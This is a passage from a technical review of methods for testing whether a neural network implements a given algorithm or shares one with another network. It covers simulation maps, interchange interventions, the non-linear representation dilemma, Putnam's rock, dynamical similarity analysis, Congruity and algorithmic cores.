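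When Kuo and colleagues let reward train the recurrent layer and bottleneck as well, the match did not consistently improve. All four errors fell slightly on the static bandit but rose on the oracle bandit. They conclude that the benefit comes largely from prediction.

The width of the bottleneck mattered little once it was wide enough. On the oracle bandit, the size of the code ranged from 1 to 32 numbers. The agent played badly and all four errors were high with one or two numbers, but the errors were similarly low at all larger sizes.

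In most of these tasks, predicting the next step comes close to stating the belief. When the accuracy in the stationary Tiger task is 0.8, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b,

so anyone who knows this prediction can calculate b. On the oracle bandit, the expected reward from an ordinary arm is 1 + 4 times the probability that it is the good one. A bottleneck that supports accurate predictions must therefore contain the belief in some form, and it is less surprising that the test finds it there.

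The static bandit is a harder case. As with the coin, the correct prediction is the same before any pull as after one reward in two pulls. A bottleneck could therefore give the correct prediction without distinguishing these histories, but the policy needs to distinguish them because an untried arm is more worth exploring. The low error in mapping the predictive agent's bottleneck to the optimal counts suggests that the bottleneck retained more than its training objective required.

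Training on reward alone is less demanding, because the agent needs to separate two histories only if they require different actions, now or later. This training also teaches the agent to estimate future reward. On the Tiger task, an agent that is sure enough to open a door gains little from recording exactly how sure it is.

### Does a better match help on new tasks?

Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with an accuracy of 0.7 and tested them, without further training, at 0.8. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, which was close to optimal, and the reward-only agent's was −25.56. The researchers attribute the difference to the predictive agent's better representations. But this was one of the two settings in which the reward-only agent had not learned the original task properly, so it may have done worse at 0.8 because it was already worse at 0.7.

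They also trained the agents on oracle bandits in which the good arm was always one of the first five, then moved it to one of the other five. The predictive agent adapted significantly faster. The same objection applies, because the reward-only agent had also failed to learn the optimal strategy on the full oracle bandit. A cleaner test would compare transfer on a task both agents had mastered, such as the static bandit.

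### Changing what a model must predict

The results so far suggest that, in general, nothing in training pushes a model to keep distinctions that don't help it predict. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, state this in terms of causal states, which is what computational mechanics calls the states of the minimal predictive machine. Two histories share a causal state only when their predictions agree under every permitted sequence of future inputs, so the grouping depends on which inputs are permitted.

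Permitting more inputs can split causal states but never merge them. If two histories agree under every input sequence in a set, they also agree under every sequence in any subset, but they may still differ under a new input. To make a model keep more of the world's state, we can therefore train it to predict under inputs it doesn't know in advance, such as an agent's future actions.

Brodjian and colleagues trained transformers with about 25 million parameters to predict what a simulator would show next. They kept the architecture fixed and changed the simulated world. Every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the past and the best possible prediction.

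They then edited the simulator's state and tried to make the same edit inside the model. One method, steering, fits a probe that maps the model's activity to the simulator's state, then shifts the activity until the probe outputs the edited state. The other fits an inverse map from simulator states to the model's activity and uses it to overwrite the activity at one layer. The two maps run in the same two directions as in the simulation test, and the check on the next prediction corresponds to D_o. The score, called the Edit Index, is −1 if the prediction still fits the unedited world and +1 if it fits the edited one.

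### Othello with simpler rules

In Othello, players place tokens on a board of 64 squares. A move must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. Brodjian and colleagues trained models only on sequences of random legal moves. They also trained models on three simpler games. In two of the three, a player may place a token next to any token of their own colour, and in two of the three, tokens never change colour. An edit changes the colour of one token after 20 moves.

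The second column of the table shows how well a linear probe reads the board, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the most common content of each square.

| Rules | Reading the board | Edit Index, linear steering | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, tokens change colour | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, colours fixed | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
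| Standard placement, colours fixed | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board in the last game is the easiest to read and the hardest to edit. Every game under these rules fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a token's colour depends only on its square. A model can therefore predict the legal moves from the occupied squares without representing colour separately. The probe scored 1.000 even on an untrained network, because it can work out each colour from the square. A network may therefore fail to match a reference machine because the reference makes distinctions the training data never required.

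The game with adjacent placement and fixed colours fits this explanation less well. Legal moves there depend on colour, so the causal state has to reflect it, yet the edits failed. But when Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to states after 20 moves, it reached +0.86. The model held the information in a form that a single map for all stages of the game did not capture, so failed edits do not prove that a model has discarded a distinction.

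### Rayworld and the unknown viewpoint

Rayworld is a flat world in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed. At each moment, the model receives a single row of pixels, one per ray cast from a fixed observer. The simulator's state is eight numbers that give each disc's position and velocity. An edit moves one disc to a new place.

With 128 rays, a linear probe explained 87% of the variance in these numbers, and a small neural network explained 97%. But steering with either failed, scoring −0.10 and −0.16, while the inverse map scored +0.59. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the model shifts the recent rows of pixels and gradually turns them into the next row, without ever forming a state with two-dimensional positions. The inverse map would then succeed by writing an approximation of that half-finished row. A successful edit in this direction therefore doesn't show that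 the model organises its state as the simulator does.

The edits also did not last, because a transformer rereads its whole history at every step and the old frames contradict the edit. In a sample of 32 cases, the inverse map's score fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step later.

Brodjian and colleagues then changed what the model had to predict. Each frame now came from a different viewpoint, and the model had to compute its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. Discs in different places can light the same rays from a single viewpoint, so the model may not need to distinguish them there, but it may need to when the next viewpoint is unknown.

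With eight rays, this raised the score for linear steering from +0.21 to +0.55, and for steering with the small neural network from −0.07 to +0.42. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, from −0.02 to +0.20 and from −0.10 to +0.14. In a control experiment with eight rays, the model could look back at the whole history after learning the viewpoint, so it no longer had to prepare a state that worked for every view. The scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61, below those of the original model with its single fixed observer.

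## How much a flexible map between states can prove

Suppose a network is in a different state after every input sequence in our sample. Then some function maps its states onto those of any other machine that reads the same inputs. To build it, we run both systems, pair the network's state after each sequence u with the other machine's state after u, and let φ be this list of pairs:

φ(N[u]) = M[u].

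No two sequences lead N to the same state, so the list never assigns two values to one state. The mapped states match M's states at every step, so the state error D_s is zero.

This works whatever M computes. M could be the counting machine, a machine that stores only the third flip, or one that reads the flips as a binary number and tests whether it is prime. An untrained network that reaches a different state for each history has a perfect map onto all three. We saw earlier that good outputs guarantee a map onto the minimal machine. When the states are distinct, the transition condition holds for every machine, even if the network's outputs are useless. Only the output condition can then fail, and checking it amounts to testing behaviour. If the objection holds, the existence of a map proves nothing about how a network works.

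### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers know a version of this argument from Hilary Putnam, who tried to prove in 1988 that a rock implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B:

1. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals.
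2. Let s_1 be the set of exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s_2 the set for the second minute, and so on. Putnam argues that outside radiation keeps changing the rock, so it is never in the same exact state twice and the seven sets don't overlap.
3. Map the states in s_1, s_3, s_5 and s_7 to A, and those in s_2, s_4 and s_6 to B.
4. Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

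Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind means running the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, that view implies that rocks have minds.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. A system implements an automaton only if it would make the right transition from each state, even in circumstances that never arose. With slightly different weather, the rock might have done something else in the third minute. The rock also has nothing corresponding to the automaton states that the run didn't visit.

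For automata with inputs, the map must therefore also hold for inputs that did not occur. Chalmers found that a system can meet this requirement with what he calls an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A system with an input memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour, provided it also has a dial with enough settings to represent any automaton states that no input reaches. For example, a device that always returns 0 and records its inputs implements a program that tests each input for primality and then returns 0 regardless of the result. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive. The input memory is equivalent to the history machine, and the reservoir effect would give an untrained network something close to one.

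Chalmers's solution is to require that states have parts. A state of what he calls a combinatorial state automaton is a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The transitions must be right for every combination of component values. Keeping a separate input record in each region wouldn't achieve this, because a component's next value usually depends on the other components, which its region's record doesn't cover. A system could still meet the requirements trivially by copying all the components into every region at each step. With three components, it would triple in size each time and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. He concludes that no physically realistic system can do this, though he leaves open how to exclude the logical possibility.

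He also says that the components must be independent of each other in some sense, though he leaves open whether a weaker condition than occupying separate regions would be enough. If each component may be an arbitrary function of the whole physical state, requiring states to have components adds nothing to the requirement for states without parts. The 2020 test has this weakness, because φ takes the network's projected state as a whole and may combine its components in any way.

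Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes Chalmers's reply and defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. A simulation test also works from a finite set of traces, so a low error on the runs used to fit φ is no better evidence that two systems run the same algorithm than Putnam's mapping is that a rock runs a program.

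A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, illustrates the problem with a list of consecutive integers. We can map each integer to one step of any computation, but the map only lists the steps, and whoever writes it has to do the computation.

### Interchange interventions

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have a test that treats states as having parts. It belongs to causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with a proposed algorithm by intervening on both. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a version by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

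One of their tasks is to take four items and decide whether

(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and then compares L with R. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces L with the value it has on another input, the source.

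| Run | Items | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 8 | true | false | false |
| Source | 1, 2, 7, 7 | false | true | false |
| Base with L from the source | 3, 3, 5, 8 | false | false | true |

To do the same in a network, we record the activity that supposedly represents L during the source run, write it over the corresponding activity in the base run, and let the network finish. After the swap, the algorithm returns "true", although both ordinary runs return "false". If the network also returns "true", this is evidence that it uses that activity as the algorithm uses L. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. He and colleagues used the same kind of swap to search for the units that carry parity.

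The value of L may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore fit an invertible linear map φ that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates, with some assigned to L and others to R. They swap the coordinates for L and use the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activity. They train φ until the network's outputs after the swaps agree with the algorithm's.

### A perfect map from any network to any algorithm

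Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activity that makes the network return it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
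- The network solves the task.

Our original objection depends on different inputs producing different activity. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. In the small network they trained on the matching task, they checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activity.

The proof constructs φ in three steps:

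1. Choose φ so that every single coordinate identifies the input. A real number has room for this because the inputs are countable. The value of L can then be looked up from its coordinate, and the value of R from another.
2. Swap the coordinate for L. The result mixes coordinates from two different inputs, so no ordinary run produces it, and we are still free to choose which activity it stands for.
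3. Choose an activity that makes the network return the output the algorithm would give. The conditions ensure that there are enough of these to keep φ invertible.

In the example, φ translates the mixture of base and source into some activity for which the network returns "true". The network need not compare L with R, because the map already contains the answer. This is the collapse Chalmers described, since arbitrary functions of the whole state again determine the parts.

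Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but they do not show that training can find it from limited data.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues compared maps of increasing power to find out what training can achieve. The weakest could only select neurons, the next was linear, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks of different sizes.

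The matching-task experiment used a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the network computes L and R. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer hinted at the location. Even before the network was trained, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

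They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then returns the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a nonlinear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which had not learned the task.

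The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The table shows how maps of different power performed on it.

| Map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
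| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance |

The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They probably arise because φ learns the task itself. Its training rewards correct outputs after a swap, so φ can learn to adjust the network's activity to produce them. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model alone, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may also have learned the task.

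But the maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. On the matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this algorithm too, but accuracy stayed at about 50% on new inputs. The map reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when it had only 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when it had 1,280,000, probably because it was too small to represent the function in the proof.

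A linear map may miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form, but an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a compromise.

### Which safeguards in the 2020 test answer the objection

Mikulik and colleagues restricted the map and measured more than the fit on the training episodes. Some of their safeguards protect the test better than others.

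Measuring the errors on 500 new episodes rules out a map that is only a list of pairs, because the list has no entry for an unseen history. On the coin with a uniform prior, about 82% of new episodes should end in a sequence of 20 flips that none of the 500 fitting episodes contained. In a sense, the test applies to a sample Chalmers's requirement that the map hold for inputs that did not occur. As before, a low error does not rule out a network that stores every input, because a map that counts the heads in a stored sequence also works on new sequences.

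The new episodes also come from the same source as the old ones. Sutter and colleagues' result with unfamiliar names suggests a harder test, such as fitting φ on nearly fair coins and measuring its errors on heavily biased ones.

The coin map has 8,642 adjustable numbers and must fit about 20,000 values, so it can't simply store them all. The map for the bandit tasks has 133,892 adjustable numbers and only about 40,000 values to fit, so testing it on new episodes guards against memorising more than its size does.

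Even a strict limit on the map's size would not exclude surplus memory. Suppose a history machine stores each flip as two numbers, (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. Adding the first numbers gives the count of heads, and adding the second gives the count of tails, so a linear map recovers the counts exactly. If the machine instead packs the whole sequence into the digits of one number, recovering the counts requires a much more complicated map, even though the stored information is the same. We can therefore use the map's size to judge how easy the counts are to read from a state, but not whether the state contains anything else.

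For this reason, a curve of error against map size is more informative than a single result. In the language-model experiments, a powerful map fitted at every stage of training, but the simplest map that fitted changed. Mikulik and colleagues used one map size for prediction and one for bandits, so they have a single point on the curve for each task. Researchers who train probes to read information from networks have discussed this problem for years. Sutter and colleagues list several of their proposals, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or measuring the trade-off between its accuracy and complexity, but say the debate was never settled.

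In an exact test on the coin, also requiring a map from the reference machine to the network resolves the objection, because an input memory that passes in one direction must fail in the other.

This protection is weaker when observations are real numbers. In the task with normally distributed observations, the optimal agent reaches the same state after 0.3 and 0.5 as after 0.5 and 0.3, but a random sample will almost never contain both histories. Apart from the shared starting state, each sampled history therefore leaves the optimal agent in a different state, and a list of pairs gives a perfect map in this direction too. Only the new episodes and the limited size of φ prevent such a map from passing. On the coin tasks, the error from surplus memory can be very small and therefore hard to measure.

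The bandit results showed that when φ maps the network's states onto the optimal agent's, the output error D_o adds little information beyond a test of behaviour.

In the opposite direction, the test measures D_o by intervention, putting a mapped state into the network and reading the output. Mikulik and colleagues fitted φ to the network's states alone, without rewarding correct outputs. Their map therefore could not have learned the task, as Sutter and colleagues' maps probably did, and a low D_o would have been real evidence that the network uses its state as the optimal agent does. But their networks often gave wrong outputs in this direction.

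Repeating the test on untrained networks shows how large the problem is but doesn't remove it. If an untrained network has a similarly low D_s, as in the bandit tasks, the trained network's low D_s is not evidence of a shared algorithm. If training greatly reduces the error, as on the coins, it has changed something about the states, but the change might only be that the network now stores the flips in a form that is easier to read.

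A direct control for the objection would keep the trained network but fit the same φ to a reference machine that tracks something irrelevant to the task, such as whether the third flip was heads. If that map worked just as well, the fit to the counting machine would mean very little.

### Letting the mapped state run on

The 2020 test also never requires the simulating machine M to continue from a mapped state, so an error at one step has no effect on the next. None of these safeguards fixes this. It would be harmless if the match were exact at every step, but an approximate match doesn't show how errors would affect M's later steps if M did continue from a mapped state.

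A stricter check puts the mapped state into M and lets M run on:

1. Run N and M on the same inputs up to step t.
2. Replace M's state with φ(s_t).
3. Give both systems the same next k inputs, without correcting M again.
4. Compare M's outputs with N's, and its state with the one it would have reached without the replacement.
5. Repeat for different values of t and k.

With k = 0, this is close to the existing test. Larger values of k show whether M's own transitions preserve the match.

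Networks that look equally good step by step can give very different results. Suppose the replacement puts each of two networks 0.01 away from its correct state. One network halves the deviation at each step, and the other doubles it.

| Steps after the replacement | Error if deviations halve | Error if deviations double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |
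| 10 | 0.00001 | 10.24 |

In ordinary runs, both networks begin in their usual starting state and never deviate, so these runs don't reveal the doubling. In an LSTM, limits on the size of the state values would eventually stop the growth. The table shows how a single error grows, whereas the earlier bound on accumulated errors allows for a new error at each step.

The check is most useful when M is the trained network. If M is the counting machine, we learn only about a machine we already understood. It adds one to the count whatever state we put it in, so an initial error stays the same.

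Comparing outputs alone is not enough here either. If we put the history machine into the state HHT when the true sequence was THH, it will still predict correctly however long it runs, and only comparing states can reveal that its record is wrong.

The run-on check is closely related to an interchange intervention. In both, we overwrite part of a running system and compare what follows with a prediction from the proposed algorithm. Swapping part of a recurrent network's state with that of another run is a more demanding test than swapping the entire state, which would be uninformative because a deterministic network would just continue the other run. Suppose a base run has two heads and one tail, and a source run has no heads and three tails. If we replace only the part of the base run's state that φ associates with heads, the counts should become (0, 1). The network should then give heads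 a probability of 1/3 and, after reading one more head, 1/2. A network that stores its flips as an ordered list might have no separate part to replace.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem also applies to this kind of check if we are free to choose φ after seeing the outputs. We should therefore fit φ to the states and fix it before intervening, so that the outputs that follow are new evidence.

Brodjian and colleagues published a one-step version of the run-on check. In their Rayworld experiment, an edited transformer predicted the edited world at first but returned to the original a step later, because it reread the old frames. A recurrent network can access earlier inputs only through its state. If its behavior stops matching an implanted state, the cause must be its own transitions or a part of the state that the map left unchanged or filled in wrongly.

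## Comparing two trained networks when neither is understood

The checks described so far compare a network with an algorithm we already understand. For most trained networks, nobody has such an algorithm. Mikulik and colleagues note that their simulation test doesn't need one, but they compared trained networks with one another only by behaviour. Kuo and colleagues compared every agent with the optimal agent. It is uncertain whether anyone has since used the test to compare two trained networks.

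Comparing two trained networks would be more informative in one respect than comparing a network with a minimal machine. If a network's outputs are good, it is guaranteed to map onto the minimal machine. Two trained networks probably both store more than they need, so no map between them is guaranteed in either direction. If we found exact maps in both directions, we would know that the networks merge the same histories, which we can't learn from their behaviour alone.

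It would also be harder to set up. The 2020 test takes its number of principal components from the optimal state, so without an optimal agent we would have to choose that number ourselves. If we keep too few components, we may discard the memory in which the networks differ. Some researchers have developed other tests for this situation, each with a different definition of what makes two networks the same.

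### Dynamical similarity analysis

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how the states of two systems change over time. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed it for recurrent networks and recordings of brain activity. They count two systems as the same if they are topologically conjugate. If the systems update their states by the functions f and g, this means that some invertible map φ, continuous in both directions, satisfies

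g(φ(s)) = φ(f(s)).

This is the transition condition from the functional definition of simulation, without inputs and with an invertible φ. It doesn't constrain outputs.

Searching for φ directly is difficult because it could be almost any function. DSA instead uses a result from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by functions of its state. With enough such functions, the system's motion becomes linear, and a matrix can describe it. The procedure is:

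1. Run both networks and record their states.
2. Replace each state with a longer list that also contains the p states before it. The number p is called the delay.
3. Compress each list to r numbers, and use regression to find the matrix A that best predicts each compressed list from the previous one.
4. Calculate the distance between the two matrices,

d(A_1, A_2) = min over C of ‖A_1 − C A_2 C⁻¹‖,

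where C may be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks of four architectures on a memory task. Each of three channels occasionally sends a pulse of 1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the last pulse on each channel. Earlier work had found that networks solve this task with eight stable states, one for each combination of pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. When the researchers compared the shapes that the networks' states traced out on the same 64 input sequences, the networks grouped by architecture. The DSA distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier using them identified a network's architecture with only about chance accuracy.

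Architecture can easily distort this kind of comparison. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that a trained and an untrained network of the same type can be more alike than two trained networks of different types. DSA avoided this problem on the memory task, but any network that succeeds at that task must distinguish eight combinations, so some of the similarity follows from the networks' behaviour.

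In a second, more demanding experiment, Ostrow and colleagues took three kinds of small noisy network that accumulate evidence in different ways, and adjusted the inputs until the average paths of their states looked the same. A classifier that used DSA distances told the three kinds apart almost perfectly. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) applies DSA to pairs of trained networks without any reference algorithm.

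### Does a small DSA distance mean the same dynamics?

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems are conjugate. The distance can be small because a rotation makes the two systems' matrices agree, even if that rotation doesn't correspond to any relabelling of the states. It can be large for conjugate systems if the correct relabelling doesn't correspond to a rotation.

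Their alternative takes a family of possible relabellings, calculates the matrix P that each one produces, and measures how far P A_1 is from A_2 P. They tested it on ten versions of the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), and on copies transformed by a known change of coordinates. Their method recognised the copies, and DSA didn't. But in every experiment, the family they supplied contained the correct relabelling. For two networks that nobody understands, we don't know which family to choose, and a very flexible one may bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified.

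DSA also ignores inputs. Two networks with identical update rules may therefore look different if they receive different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit a model with a separate term for the input x:

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B x_t.

The matrix B describes an input's immediate effect on the state, AB its effect one step later, A²B its effect two steps later, and so on. InputDSA looks for the rotation that best aligns these effects in the two systems. It then gives separate scores for the state matrices and the input matrices.

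Huang and colleagues used it on 15 agents they had trained separately to find the source of an odour in simulated wind. The five best agents succeeded in 20% to 65% of test episodes, and the five worst never did. The best agents responded to inputs in similar ways, and their responses clearly differed from those of the worst agents. The two groups' state matrices did not differ significantly.

The model assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may not capture inputs that multiply the state. Regression also can't separate the state and input terms when the input depends linearly on the state, which could happen with an agent whose actions determine what it sees next.

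The coin machines show what InputDSA can detect. Let the input be (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. The counting machine adds the input to its counts, so a flip has the same effect on the state however long ago it happened. Suppose the history machine has 20 slots and each new flip moves the older ones along by one, so a flip from three steps ago affects a different slot from a flip two steps ago.

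No rotation can turn 20 identical effects into 20 separate ones. Using the exact matrices for 20 steps, with zeros added to the counting machine's state to make the sizes equal, the squared distance is about 62, out of a possible 80 for matrices of this size. Under InputDSA, the machines therefore count as different. The distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which machine has the extra memory.

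The original DSA may give a misleading answer because of its delays. We can tell how the coin landed between two successive states by comparing their pairs of counts. A list of the counting machine's last 21 states therefore contains the whole sequence of 20 flips, although no single state does. Delays help when researchers can record only part of a system, but here they add memory that the counting machine lacks. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the delay needs careful tuning even for its intended purpose.

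### Interpretive equivalence

Interpretability researchers try to describe the algorithm a network uses for a task, and they call this description an interpretation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without finding out what it is. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation describes it correctly, and they call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations.

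Nobody can list all the implementations, so the test, called Congruity, samples some by altering the networks:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Remove or change some of them to make a variant, which should still use the same algorithm.
2. Record the hidden activity of both networks and their variants on the task.
3. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly linear regression predicts each one's activity from the other's.
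4. Give one point if the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and another point if the same is true of the second network.
5. Repeat this n times and add up the points to get s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time. Each round then gives one point on average, and the score is close to 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, each round gives two points and the score is 0.

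Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. For each algorithm, they made 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how similar two different algorithms are.

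They then compared language models that complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something, as in the example with Ann and Ben. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this and the Pythia models another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, the families also differ in architecture and training data, so this experiment can't show whether the test detected the algorithm or something else the models in a family share. The experiment with six known algorithms is better evidence.

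The theory behind Congruity relates the distance between activities, d_repr, to the distance between interpretations, d_interp. The latter is large if some implementation of one interpretation is far from every implementation of the other. In simplified form, the two main results are

(d_repr − errors) / (L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ d_repr + κ_1 + κ_2 + errors.

L measures how much a small change in a network's components can change its recorded activity. κ_1 and κ_2 measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, its κ is large, and similar activity guarantees little.

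The error terms include how badly a linear map recovers the hidden activity from the outputs. This can be a serious weakness for systems with memory. The counting machine gives the same prediction in the states (0, 0) and (10, 10), which are about 14 apart, so any estimate of the state from the prediction must be wrong by at least 7 for one of them. Errors this large make the bounds nearly uninformative.

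The Congruity score for the coin machines depends on which alterations we allow. If we may only remove single slots from the history machine, it has no usable variants, because every stored flip affects the prediction. Each machine is then closest to itself, and the score is 0. But we could also shuffle the stored flips without changing the prediction. After 20 flips, a randomly shuffled record contains no information about the original beyond the counts. The counting machine is then at least as close to the original history machine as the shuffled variant is, and the score can rise as high as 1. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the interventions determine the level at which the test compares algorithms.

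### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman looks for the part of a network's activity that a task depends on, which he calls its algorithmic core, and compares only that part across networks. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Extract.** Record the activity at some layer, and calculate how sensitive the task's outputs are to a small change in each direction. Keep the few directions in which the activity varies a lot and the outputs are sensitive.
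2. **Validate.** Remove everything except the core and check that the network still performs the task. Then remove only the core and check that performance falls to near chance. The core is sufficient if it passes the first check and necessary if it passes the second.
3. **Identify.** Fit a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its current one, and calculate the eigenvalues of this matrix, which stay the same under any change of coordinates.

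Two networks count as the same if their cores match after a linear change of coordinates and the fitted matrices have the same eigenvalues.

The three small transformers whose cores correlated at about 0.99 had learned to predict a four-symbol Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In each network, 3 of the 64 dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, and removing those 3 reduced accuracy to chance. The eigenvalues of the fitted matrices closely matched those of the chain's table of transition probabilities, apart from the eigenvalue 1 that every such table has.

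This match is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it appears. If a network only gave each symbol its own vector, the average next vector would still follow the chain's transition probabilities, so the fitted matrix would have the right eigenvalues for almost any choice of vectors. The match therefore shows that the core represents the current symbol, but not how the network predicts the next one. The task also requires no memory, because the current symbol is the latest input.

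Schiffman comes closer to testing a transition. He studied six pretrained language models, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, on a version of the task with Ann and Ben. He extracted one core at the name that appears twice and another, in a later layer, at the last word, then fitted a matrix to ordinary runs to predict the later core from the earlier one. He tested the matrix by intervening, replacing the earlier core with its state from a sentence in which the other name appears twice. A model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change in the later core. A matrix from another model explained 60% after he aligned the two models' activity, and about 0% when he shuffled the alignment. This resembles an approximate version of the transition condition.

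The size of a core is a poor guide to the size of the algorithm. When Schiffman trained transformers on modular addition for much longer than necessary, their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which one might expect to simplify the network. But suppose m equally useful copies of a computation must together produce a signal of strength δ. Each copy needs strength δ/m, and the total penalty is proportional to

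m · (δ/m)² = δ²/m,

which falls as the number of copies rises. Such redundancy differs from surplus memory. A network that stores the counts five times has no more states than one that stores them once, so it can still pass an exact simulation test in both directions.

In the coin example, this method treats the two machines as the same. After 20 flips, the history machine's prediction depends only on how many slots contain heads. Its core is the single direction that adds up the heads, and the counting machine's core contains the same number. The method's first step discards the order of the flips because it doesn't affect the output. This is useful if we want to know what determines the network's answer, but it removes the surplus memory we would need to compare the complete state machines.

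### The tests side by side

The table includes the 2020 simulation test for comparison.

| Test | What it compares | Are inputs controlled? | Does it intervene? | Can the verdict differ by direction? | Effect of a non-minimal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation test | States and outputs after a fitted map | Yes, both systems read the same sequences | Partly, it implants a state and reads one output | Yes | Raises the error only in maps onto that network, sometimes very little |
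| DSA | Matrices that describe how states change | Researchers can use the same inputs, but the model ignores them | No | No | Can raise the distance, but delays and compression may hide the difference |
| InputDSA | The same, with a separate matrix for inputs | Yes, the model includes them | No | No | Raises the distance if the fitted model captures the extra memory |
| Congruity | Hidden activity of networks and their variants | Yes, for two networks on one task | Yes, it alters components | No | Lowers the score unless the alterations remove the extra memory |
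| Algorithmic cores | Directions that the task's outputs depend on | Yes, when matching cores | Yes, it removes or replaces cores | Not when matching cores, but possibly when transferring a matrix | Drops memory that doesn't affect the outputs, while redundant copies enlarge the core |

Only the simulation test is designed to show which of two networks retains more information about past inputs. Congruity and the core method provide better evidence that the activity they compare affects the network's behaviour, because they alter the network and observe the result. InputDSA comes closest to comparing the next-state functions, but it compares linear approximations of them.

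### Transformers as state machines

Ostrow and colleagues suggest that DSA could also apply to generative transformers, though they didn't test this. Whether a transformer is a state machine depends on what we take as its state.

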